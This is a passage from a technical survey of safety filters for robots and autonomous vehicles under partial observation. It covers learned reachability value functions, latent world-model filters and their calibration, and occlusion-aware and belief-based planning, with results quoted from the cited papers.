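Training can make such a filter too optimistic. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label of the training examples that share an input. If the box and the trolley are equally common in the training data, the best prediction is 0.25, which is positive. The filter therefore lets the vehicle continue, although the worst case is −0.5.

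A latent vector $z$ can retain information from earlier observations. Many world models compute it from the previous latent vector, the last command and the new image, much as a Kalman filter uses a new measurement to correct its prediction. The vector $z$ is an information state if any two histories that lead to the same $z$ have the same possible futures under every sequence of commands. Training may produce this property but does not guarantee it.

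### A value network for a walking robot

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (December 2024) presented a filter of the first kind for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They call the approach observation-conditioned reachability. The same network is meant to protect the robot in unfamiliar places and under controllers it was not trained with.

A complete model of a walking robot has too many state variables for a grid. Lin and colleagues model only the robot's position and heading, with a forward speed of up to 2 m/s and a turn rate of up to 2 rad/s as the controls. A separate walking controller turns these two commands into leg movements. They treat slipping, slow responses and other model errors as a disturbance, with one bound for position and one for heading.

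In this model the robot can stop instantly, so if the disturbance bound is zero, it can always stand still and $V = l$. The disturbance bound therefore also has to cover the distance a real robot needs to stop.

They generated the training data as follows:

1. Place between 1 and 10 round obstacles, with radii of 0.1 to 1 m, at random in a 10 by 10 m area. Draw random disturbance bounds of up to 1 m/s and 2 rad/s.
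2. Compute the converged value function on a grid.
3. Place the robot at random positions and compute its scan, which consists of distances in 100 directions.
4. For each scan, record $V$ and $\nabla V$ at random states that no obstacle hides from the scanner.

The network takes the state, the two disturbance bounds and the 100 distances as input. It learns to match both $V$ and its gradient. Computing the data for 1,000 training and 100 validation worlds took about 35 minutes, and training took eight hours.

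The 100 directions are 3.6 degrees apart. Beyond about 3.2 m, the gap between neighbouring rays is more than 20 cm, so the smallest training obstacle can fit between them. The scan is then the same whether or not the obstacle is there.

### Estimating the disturbance and switching

While the robot is running, the filter compares the robot's actual position with the position that the simple model predicts from two seconds earlier. The difference divided by two seconds is an estimate of the disturbance. The filter collects these estimates over the last two seconds, discards the highest and lowest tenth, and sets the bound to the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations.

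This averaging delays the response to a sudden change. Suppose the robot has been moving exactly as predicted and then starts sliding at 0.5 m/s. The formula gives a bound of only about 0.04 m/s after half a second and 0.48 m/s after two seconds. Lin and colleagues name this delay as one cause of the remaining collisions.

The filter passes the proposed command while the network's output $V_\psi$ is above a margin $\delta$. Otherwise it chooses the closest command that satisfies

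$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla V_\psi \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge -s, \qquad s \ge 0.$$

When $s = 0$, the command keeps $V_\psi$ from falling under any permitted disturbance. A heavy penalty keeps $s$ small, but because $s$ can be positive, the filter always finds a command, even when none is safe.

The margin $\delta$ comes from a conformal test on 10 million points from the 100 validation worlds. The network overestimated $V$ by more than 0.49 m at no more than 1% of the points, so $\delta$ is 0.49 m. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 m. The stated confidence is almost 100%, but it applies to the 100 validation worlds, and the 10 million points provide much less information about a new world. The room-by-room calibration of Mei and colleagues avoids this problem because each room contributes a single score.

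The margin also makes the filter cautious in tight spaces. $V$ never exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a passage narrower than 0.98 m, an accurate network therefore cannot output more than 0.49 m, so the filter is active along the whole passage.

### Results across controllers

In simulation, the robot had to cross an area with four random obstacles while carrying an unusual load on an unusually slippery or rough floor. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in a collision. ABS (Agile But Safe) is an earlier method whose learned value function is specific to one controller.

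| Main controller | No filter | ABS filter | No disturbance estimate | No calibration margin | Complete filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, from ABS | 25 | 20 | 35 | 19 | 9 |
| Sampling-based planner | 28 | – | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Heads straight for the goal | 80 | – | 79 | 55 | 8 |

The complete filter also slowed the robot. With the learned controller, the average speed in successful runs fell from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s.

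Lin and colleagues ran five controllers through a maze on the real robot, ten times each with the filter and ten times each without it. The robot collided in 31 of the 50 runs without the filter and in one run with it. When they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle, it collided in 48 runs without the filter and nine with it. With ABS's own controller on the oil, the robot collided in eight of ten runs using the ABS filter and in one using the new filter.

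The robot also walked outdoors on rough ground and slowed down in time when someone put a box in front of it. In narrow corridors, however, the filter was too cautious. Lin and colleagues suspect that corridor scans differ too much from the training scans, which contained scattered round obstacles and no walls. For the corridor demonstrations, they used only the readings from a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and removed the calibration margin, which also removed the statistical guarantee.

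### Turning the scan directly into barriers

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, October 2026) presents another filter that reads a laser scan, but it has no learned value function. It treats every laser return as an obstacle point with its own barrier function. Its backup manoeuvre is to reduce the commanded speeds to zero.

At every step the filter simulates this stop and checks 20 moments along it against 120 returns, which gives 2,400 conditions. It adds conditions on the current state, the end of the stop and the input limits, then combines them all with a smooth minimum,

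$$\text{softmin}(c_1,\dots,c_n) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa c_i}.$$

The result is never above the smallest $c_i$, so if it is positive, every condition holds. It is at most $(\log n)/\kappa$ below the smallest $c_i$, so a larger $\kappa$ tightens this bound and loses less of the margin. The filter then has a single linear constraint, and a short formula gives the closest command that satisfies it. A filter step took 2.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 30.5 when an optimiser handled the conditions separately.

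The theorem covers a simplified motion model, a filter that acts continuously, and a backup manoeuvre checked only at sampled times. This design avoids errors in a value network, but the two-worlds problem remains. A ray that hits nothing adds no barrier, and neither does an obstacle hidden behind another.

Cinun and Hu trained the main controller with the filter running, so their results measure the two together. On the simulated training layouts, a Unitree Go2 reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it. On three unfamiliar layouts, success with the filter was 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4%, falling as the obstacles became less like those in training. On the hardest layout, the other 38.6% of runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. On two real layouts, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of 30 runs each.

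The filter was active in all these runs, so any collision means that at least one premise of the theorem did not hold. Possible causes include the simplified motion model and the 0.1-second interval between commands.

### Reachability inside a world model

Filters of the second kind compute reachability inside a world model, a network that predicts how observations will change when the robot acts. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced these latent safety filters. They have three learned parts:

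- The encoder turns observations into a latent vector $z$.
- The latent dynamics predict the next latent vector $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and a command $a_t$.
- The failure classifier $l(z)$, trained on recordings labelled as safe or failed, is positive for safe latent vectors and plays the role of the failure function.

The value function then satisfies the equation

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z_t) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(z_t),\; \max_{a_t} V(\hat{z}_{t+1}) \Big\}.$$

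For $\gamma = 1$, this is the discrete-time safety problem without a disturbance. A grid cannot cover a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, so reinforcement learning approximates $V$ and the fallback policy from futures that the world model generates.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 because this makes the learning stable, but it also changes what the sign of $V$ means. Suppose $l$ is 1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure, and a failure is unavoidable in exactly $n$ steps. The equation then gives

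$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for $n \ge 69$. A filter could therefore classify a state as safe although nothing can prevent a failure 69 steps later.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid provides the exact answer. Out of 250 starting states from which the exact controller keeps the car safe, the fallback policy learned from images kept it safe in 240. A policy trained the same way on the true state kept it safe in 246, so using images reduced safety only slightly in this case.

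Manipulation is harder. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. In 1,000 runs, the main controller failed 41% of the time, and a latent safety filter reduced this only to 30%.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by providing an image, so the failure set need not be fixed in advance. The filter treats a latent vector as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent vector exceeds a calibrated threshold. This still depends on the encoder preserving whatever makes the pictured situation dangerous.

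### Hot wax and opaque bottles

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when a camera doesn't show the variable that matters. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*.)

In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. The main controller leaves the pan there. A latent filter that used both colour and thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that used only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of trials. They call the second filter's problem an estimation gap, because its observations don't reveal whether the system is failing now.

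They measure the gap with mutual information,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $Y$ is the safety label, $X$ is the observation and the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. Divided by $H(Y)$, the result is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it determines the label completely. The estimate was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal images. Ordinary accuracy made the colour images look much better, at 87% compared with 97%. The estimate is a lower bound obtained with a simple classifier, so a low number can also mean that the classifier missed information that was there.

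In the second experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened, so the mutual information is high, at 0.96. But it doesn't show in advance whether the bottle is full, which Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once.

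The problem barely shows in an overall test score. On recorded movements, predictions of future failures scored 0.988 with the camera alone and 0.991 with the touch sensor, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was obvious only when the two models disagreed. In those cases, the scores were 0 and 0.74, respectively.

### Two repairs and their costs

In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues kept colour images as the only input but trained the world model to predict thermal images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information did not improve, since the input was the same, and the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with the thermal camera. It had learned that lifting the pan helps but still could not detect when lifting was necessary.

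For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and used 50 recorded spills to calibrate the predicted spill probability above which the filter intervenes. To let through about 12% of spills, the threshold had to be 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for the one with touch.

| Filter | Full bottle, pours allowed | Empty bottle, pours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

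Both filters came close to the target, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours and 86% of harmful ones. Full and empty bottles look the same to the camera, so calibration could reduce spills only by blocking most pours.

### What the encoder discards

An encoder $E$ can also lose information that the camera recorded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state this limit as a proposition in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Let $g(x)$ be the observation in state $x$, and let the filter's decision be a function $r(z,u)$ of the latent vector $z$ and the proposed command $u$. If $E(g(x)) = E(g(x'))$, the filter makes the same decision in $x$ and $x'$ for every $u$. If $u is safe in only one of these states, the filter is wrong in one of them, however well it is trained.

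If the observations themselves are equal, as they are with the bottle, the latent vectors will be equal whatever the encoder. If only the latent vectors are equal, a different encoder may solve the problem.

Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent space. They group recorded steps with similar latent vectors and commands into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a dangerous step. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded dangerous step must also block these safe steps, so the overlap is the minimum share of safe steps it will refuse.

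In their test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and velocity readings. They compared three filters: a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

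| | Unchanged world model | Trained partly on labels | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, if the block is the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The world model had learned to predict the ball's motion but recorded almost nothing about where the block was. The first filter was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. It made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It still met its 2% target because most dangers came from the maze walls, which never move. With the separate encoder, the filter decided correctly in both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

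With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, although 6% of runs still ended in contact with a wall. These results come from one maze and one world model. The refusal rates also depend on the classifier, since the same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when given the true state.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A world model also makes predictions about situations it has no data for, and it can wrongly predict that a dangerous situation is safe. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain failure region. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it generated images of the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that entering the failure region is harmless.

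Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent vector, each as a Gaussian distribution $p_k$, and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

If all $K$ networks predict the same random outcome, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each network is confident but they predict different outcomes, $u$ is large. The filter then adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set by using

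$$\tilde{l}(z,u) = \min\{\, l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\}$$

as its failure function, where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The value function accounts for future disagreement too, so the fallback policy steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from conformal prediction on recorded trajectories that resemble the training data. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because the recordings contain none.

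In a test with the simulated car, the training data contained no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%.

In the block task, UNISafe reduced failures to 20%, compared with 30% for the ordinary latent filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty reduced failures to 18% but left 28% unfinished. Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 command sequences that had knocked the tower over. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the ordinary filter.

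*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) corrects the value function while the robot is running. The method estimates the world model's prediction error by comparing its predictions with the observations that follow, then adjusts the safety value accordingly. As with the quadruped's disturbance estimate, an error has to occur before the robot can measure it.

### Which errors a test set can bound

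Comparing the filter's decisions with actual outcomes on a test set can bound the combined effect of errors in the encoder, the classifier and the value network. Mootz and colleagues do this with a classifier score that is higher for more dangerous actions. They use conformal prediction on $n$ dangerous actions held out from training to set the refusal threshold at the score with rank $\lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$ from the bottom. A new dangerous action from the same distribution then passes with probability at most $\delta$. The proof makes no assumption about the encoder's quality, so the bound still holds with a poor encoder, but the filter refuses more actions.

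But the bound is an average over all dangers, as the 15.3% for the block shows, and it applies to one action at a time. If one action in six is dangerous, as in the recordings of random actions, and 2% of those pass, the chance that at least one dangerous action passes in 60 independent actions is about 18%.

The test also needs enough failures, because the smallest $\delta$ that $n$ examples can support is $1/(n+1)$. With the 50 recorded spills, the bound could not go below about 2%. A bound of 0.1% would require 999 spills.

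Errors in the value network are harder to isolate in a latent filter than in the quadruped's filter. Lin and colleagues could compare their network with a grid solution, though only for the simplified model. A latent space has no such reference solution. The designer can run the fallback policy and record whether it avoids failure, but a failure may mean either that no policy could have avoided it from that state or that the fallback policy was poor. This matters less in the maze, where the fallback just brakes the ball to a stop.

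A test set cannot reveal errors in its own labels. In the wax experiment, the label depends on the average brightness of the thermal image, so a small spot could overheat while the label stayed "safe". A filter that reproduced every label perfectly would still miss the overheating. Mootz and colleagues trained all their networks on faulty labels, which ignored contacts during an action and counted only those during the braking that followed. They corrected the labels before the final tests.

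The bound also does not carry over to a different distribution. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, whereas the planner proposes actions that lead towards a goal. They leave extending the bound to such actions for future work. Installing a filter also changes which situations the robot encounters, so even recordings of the same planner without the filter may not be representative. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for recognising familiar transitions, not for the filter as a whole. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur during operation.

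## Moving to gain information

A robot can enlarge its safe set by observing more of its surroundings, but a safety filter doesn't make it do so. If the main controller stops the robot in front of an unexplored doorway, the filter of Bajcsy and colleagues allows that command at every step, and the robot stays safely where it is. The fallback control doesn't help either, because it steers the robot away from unseen space.

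Designers can build information gathering into the system in three ways. First, the planner can seek good viewpoints inside the current safe set without changing the value function. The exploration planner of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues does this, as does the planner of Janson and colleagues, which takes corners wide. Second, the value function can account for what future measurements will reveal, as the exact value $J$ over consistent sets does. It then permits movements that would be unsafe if the robot learned nothing more. Third, a separate objective can reward information, with the filter limiting how the robot pursues it.

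### A blind corner at two distances from the wall

A vehicle drives along a corridor towards a crossing lane. The wall on its right ends 2 m before the lane, and carts may come out from behind the wall at up to 2 m/s. The vehicle brakes at 2 m/s². For simplicity, the vehicle and the carts are points. The vehicle can drive either 1 m or 2 m from the wall.

When the vehicle is $D$ metres short of the corner and $s$ metres from the wall, similar triangles give the length of lane it can see to the right of its own path:

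$$\frac{s\,(D+2)}{D}.$$

A robot 2 m from the corner sees 2 m of the lane if it is 1 m from the wall, and 4 m if it is 2 m from the wall.

At speed $v$, the vehicle can delay its decision until the distance to the lane, $D + 2$, equals its braking distance, $v^2/4$. If no cart is in view at that moment, it may continue only if it will cross the lane before a hidden cart could reach its path:

$$\frac{D+2}{v} < \frac{s\,(D+2)}{2D} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D < \frac{s v}{2}.$$

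Substituting $D = v^2/4 - 2$ gives the permitted speed,

$$v < s + \sqrt{s^2 + 8}.$$

| | 1 m from the wall | 2 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 4 m/s | 5.5 m/s |
| Braking distance at that speed | 4 m | 7.5 m |
| Visible lane at the last moment to brake | 2 m | 2.7 m |
| Time for the vehicle or a hidden cart to reach the crossing point | 1 s | 1.4 s |

Moving one metre sideways over a 20 m approach adds only 2.5 cm to the route and raises the speed limit by more than a third. A filter would allow this route but would never steer the vehicle onto it. If the main controller keeps the vehicle near the wall at 5 m/s, the filter brakes.

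The best position also depends on where the danger could come from. If the corridor is 3 m wide and carts can come from either side, moving away from one wall brings the vehicle closer to the other, so the middle is best, with a speed limit of 4.7 m/s.

This calculation already relies on future measurements. At 10 m from the corner, 2 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 2.4 seconds to reach the lane, but a hidden cart could reach the vehicle's path in 1.2 seconds. If the vehicle had to decide now, it could not cross. But it can wait to decide until it is 4.25 m from the corner, and by then it will see enough of the lane to cross safely if the lane is clear.

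### A game against a hidden road user

Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, formulate this reasoning as a game between a car and another road user who starts out of sight and tries to cause a collision. The other road user always knows both players' states, while the car knows only its own until the other road user enters its field of view, and knows both from then on.

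After detection, this is an ordinary reachability game with a value function $V(x,y)$, where $x$ is the car's state and $y$ is the other player's. The danger zone around the car is

$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{\, y : V(x,y) \le 0 \,\},$$

the states from which the other player can force a collision even though the car can see it.

Before detection, the only thing the car can learn about the other player is that it hasn't appeared yet. The car can work out in advance what this will rule out at each moment, so it loses nothing by committing to a route until something appears. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ contain every state that the other player could have reached by time $t$ without being visible from that route. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can guarantee safety if and only if some route avoids the known obstacles and satisfies

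$$\mathcal{H}_t \cap \mathcal{B}(x_t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the two sets never overlap, the other player must come into view before it reaches the danger zone, and the car can then evade it. If they overlap at some time, the other player may already have entered the danger zone unseen, and the car is no longer guaranteed to escape.

A wider approach to a corner reveals more of the road, which shrinks the hidden set $\mathcal{H}_t$, and a lower speed shrinks the danger zone $\mathcal{B}$. In the corridor example, the vehicle travels at 4 m/s, 1 m from the wall. When it has to decide, the danger zone extends 2 m along the lane, and the hidden set begins exactly where the danger zone ends.

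Earlier planners used only the current view and kept the car away from everywhere a hidden vehicle might reach. This is stricter than necessary because a hidden vehicle will follow only one of its possible paths. The car needs a safe response to each path, but it doesn't need a single route that is safe against all of them.

The theorem assumes perfect perception within the field of view and at most one hidden opponent. If there could be more than one, the car has to avoid everywhere the others might go, as in the older methods. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that handling only one-to-one encounters undermines safety in dense traffic. Treating the extra opponents as obstacles in this way answers the objection, but the car then loses much of the efficiency the game was meant to provide.

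Solving the full game takes too long while driving, so Zhang and Fisac check a small set of evasive manoeuvres that end in a state where the car can remain safe. The computed danger zone is therefore larger than the true one, which preserves the safety guarantee. The planner also predicts what the car will see along each route, assuming that nothing new appears. A wrong prediction can slow the car but does not make it unsafe, because the car checks each next step against its actual view before taking it. The planner maximises progress and has no reward for information, but a route with a better view often allows more progress.

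### Results on summits, at junctions and behind a truck

Zhang and Fisac tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA against a baseline that avoids the hidden vehicle's entire reachable set. In the first scenario, the car approached the top of a hill at 30 m/s, and a stationary obstacle may have been hidden on the other side. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop. The new planner slowed down less than the baseline because it accounted for the view the car would gain on the way up.

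At a T-junction, parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. In one run, another car came into view too far away to be dangerous, and the planner accelerated through the junction. In another run, the other car came into view earlier and would have entered the danger zone, so the planner stopped and waited. The baseline stopped before the junction and never entered it.

Information gathering is clearest in the third scenario. The car began 10 m behind a slow truck on a two-way road. It first dropped back, which improved its view past the truck, then moved into the oncoming lane while keeping the option to return. It overtook when the road was clear enough, but braked and returned to its lane when an oncoming car appeared earlier. The baseline stayed behind the truck.

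These are individual runs without collision rates, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it works. They also used exact positions from the simulator for all visible vehicles.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) separates the planner's role from the filter's in a similar test on a road crest. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time when a stationary one appeared. A second version added a safety filter that checked for possible hidden vehicles. The proposed planner slowed down early, so it stopped in time without the filter having to intervene.

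*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) instead searches for the hidden vehicle's path that leaves the car with the worst outcome, even after the car chooses its best response. This is useful for testing a planner, but failing to find a dangerous path does not prove that none exists.

### Learning about the other agent

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) considers a robot that can see another agent but doesn't know its type. In the main example, a car approaches someone who is crossing the road either on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can move at up to 8 m/s but only in one direction.

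The robot keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$ and updates it after every movement it observes. Hu and colleagues add this belief to the state of the reachability game. Leaving out the goal and the noise, the value function satisfies

$$V(x,b) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{a \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}(b)} V(x',b') \Big\}, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{A}}(b) = \bigcup_{\theta:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} \mathcal{A}_\theta.$$

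Here $\mathcal{A}_\theta$ contains the actions available to type $\theta$, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. The robot protects itself only against the actions of types whose current probability is at least $\epsilon$.

Suppose both types start at 50% and $\epsilon$ is 20%. If the person makes two movements that are each three times as likely for a pedestrian, the probability of a Segway falls to 25% and then to 10%. The robot can now ignore the Segway's top speed. If the person later moves enough like a Segway rider, that probability rises above $\epsilon$ and the robot must consider the faster actions again. The value function accounts for this possibility because the belief is part of the state.

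Both players therefore have a reason to influence the belief. In one simulation, an adversarial pedestrian tried to hide its type by alternating between the two ways of moving. The car turned left, which drew the pedestrian in a direction a Segway could not go. This revealed its type, and the car then turned right and passed safely in front.

The guarantee holds only if the person never takes an action that only types the robot considers unlikely would take. Hu and colleagues call this condition the inference hypothesis. It is an assumption about how well the robot learns, not a physical limit on the person, so a Segway rider whom the robot has mistaken for a pedestrian can still accelerate.

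In 1,000 simulated trials of a simplified version solved on a grid, the Deception Game policy had no failures when the hypothesis held, and took 4.7 seconds on average. A policy that always protected against both types also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. When the simulated person could also take actions from types with a probability as low as 5%, the Deception Game policy failed in 3.3% of trials, while the more cautious policy never failed.

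The full example has 18 state variables, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning, which removes the theoretical guarantee. The policy failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary that obeyed the hypothesis and in 36.4% against one without that restriction. The cautious policy failed in 8.1% of trials against the second adversary but completed the task in only 16%.

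### When looking is the safest action

A probabilistic value function can also favour actions that reveal something. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, consider a robot that faces one of several possible tasks without knowing which. The task determines how the robot moves and which states are unsafe. Their value function is the highest probability of never failing, given the physical state and the belief about the task. Writing $s$ for this pair, it satisfies

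$$V^{\text{prob}}(s) = \max_{u} \; g(s) \sum_{o} \Pr[\,o \mid s,u\,]\; V^{\text{prob}}(s_{u,o}),$$

where $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $s_{u,o}$ is the updated pair after command $u$ and observation $o$. The ordinary belief is enough here because the robot notices every failure.

Suppose one manoeuvre is safe only on a dry floor and another only on ice, and the robot believes the floor is dry with probability 80%. If it chooses immediately, its chance of staying safe is at most 80%. A brief brake test that identifies the floor, but causes a failure 1% of the time, raises that chance to 99%. The test therefore scores higher under the equation, without any separate reward for information.

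For training, Li and colleagues use a discounted version, whose value is the probability of avoiding failure until a random end time, with a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which failure is certain after 100 steps still has a value of 63%, because the run will probably end first. Their practical algorithm replaces the exact belief with a learned summary of past observations, which the proofs do not cover.

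However, if standing still is safe forever, its value is already 1, and more information can't raise it. A value function that measures only safety therefore gives the robot a reason to look only when it can't stay safe by stopping, as with the robot that keeps moving towards the pillar. Otherwise, the robot needs a goal to give it a reason to look. Zhang and Fisac's planner maximises progress, and the full Deception Game requires the robot to reach a target.

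### The route past the beacon

In the beacon study of Paudel and Borquez, the car's route changes the covariance and therefore how much the filter enlarges the obstacle.

In a one-dimensional version that ignores heading errors, with their noise settings, the standard deviation settles at 10 cm if the car stays 1 m from the beacon and at 17 cm if it stays 4 m away. At $\kappa = 3$, the obstacle grows by 0.30 m in the first case and 0.51 m in the second. A belief with the same estimated position can therefore be safe if the car stayed near the beacon and unsafe if it stayed farther away.

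The study does not demonstrate deliberate information seeking. The main controller steers towards a goal on the far side of the obstacle from the beacon, and nothing makes it stay close to the beacon. The value function accounts for how the route will change the covariance, so its fallback could in principle choose a route with better readings. But the beacon, the obstacle's centre and the goal lie on one line, so passing on the left or right gives equally good readings. This layout therefore can't show whether the filter would choose the side with better information.

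The one-second horizon also limits what the filter could gain. In the one-dimensional version, the variance takes about three seconds to adjust when the car is 4 m from the beacon. A detour whose benefit comes only after several seconds has little effect on the computed value.

### Does exploration enlarge the safe set?

If the world is static, the map is correct, and the filter treats unseen space as an obstacle, exploration can never shrink the safe set, because known free space only grows. A newly discovered obstacle doesn't shrink the set either, because the filter already treated that space as blocked.

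The robot may still gain nothing useful. For example, it can see an empty room through a gap too narrow for it to pass, and add the room to its map. The safe set then includes states inside the room, but the robot can't get to them.

New data can shrink the safe set if they reveal an obstacle in space that the map had marked as free. The observation then corrects an error in the old safe set, even though it leaves the robot less room to move. This happens more often with methods that don't treat unseen space as an obstacle. In the planner of Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, which retreats to safe regions known in advance, each newly detected obstacle can only remove possible retreats. In *SCRAMPPI*, the robot also uses its sensor to find new recovery regions, so exploration can add places to retreat to.

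If obstacles move, the known free space shrinks in directions the robot isn't looking. In the open hall described earlier, where unseen pedestrians can cross a clear radius of 3 m in two seconds, a robot with a 60-degree camera would have to turn faster than 2.6 rad/s to look in every direction often enough.

Exploration can also end while the goal is still out of sight, because the robot would have to enter unseen space to get the next useful view. For example, a laser scanner registers a plastic strip curtain across a warehouse doorway as an obstacle, and the robot could see behind it only by driving through. The filter will never allow this, however many other views the robot collects. The robot needs information from another source, such as a sensor on the other side or a trusted floor plan.

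### What guaranteed progress would require

Proving that the robot eventually makes progress requires several conditions that a safety proof does not. Until the robot knows a safe way to the goal, it must always be able to reach another useful viewpoint through its current safe set. The planner must find this viewpoint and send the robot there. $V$ must also stay above the filter's margin $\varepsilon$ along the whole route, or the filter may turn the robot back on every attempt.

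Each view must also add at least a fixed amount of new space. If every view of a 100 m² floor adds at least 0.5 m², the robot needs at most 200 views. Without such a minimum, successive views might add 1, 0.5, 0.25 m² and so on, for a total that never exceeds 2 m². The space already gained must also stay valid, which rules out moving obstacles and maps that shrink with drift, unless the robot gains space faster than it loses it.

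Vahs and colleagues formulate a similar condition for a robot that must reduce uncertainty about its own state. They use a function $W(b)$ that is positive while the belief is too uncertain. At every such belief, some command must lower the expected value of $W$ by at least $\min(W,\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant. A known theorem bounds the expected number of steps by $W/\eta$, rounded up. If $W$ starts at 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the robot needs at most 20 steps on average.

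They learn $W$ with reinforcement learning, since a robot guided by a measure of only the next step can get stuck. In the middle of a featureless hall, for example, no single step would reveal the robot's position, but driving to a wall would. They also state conditions under which the learned function satisfies the theorem.

The bound holds only while the robot applies commands that reduce $W$. If the safety filter replaces those commands, the robot may stay uncertain indefinitely, much as the robot in the wall-bumping task stayed put under the stricter safety requirement. A proof of both safety and progress would have to show that at every step some command satisfies both conditions.

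Progress also depends on what other road users do. Zhang and Fisac's theorem guarantees that the car stays safe at the junction, but if traffic never leaves a gap, the car never crosses. Hu and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its target, but only from states where the other agent cannot prevent it, and only while the inference hypothesis holds.
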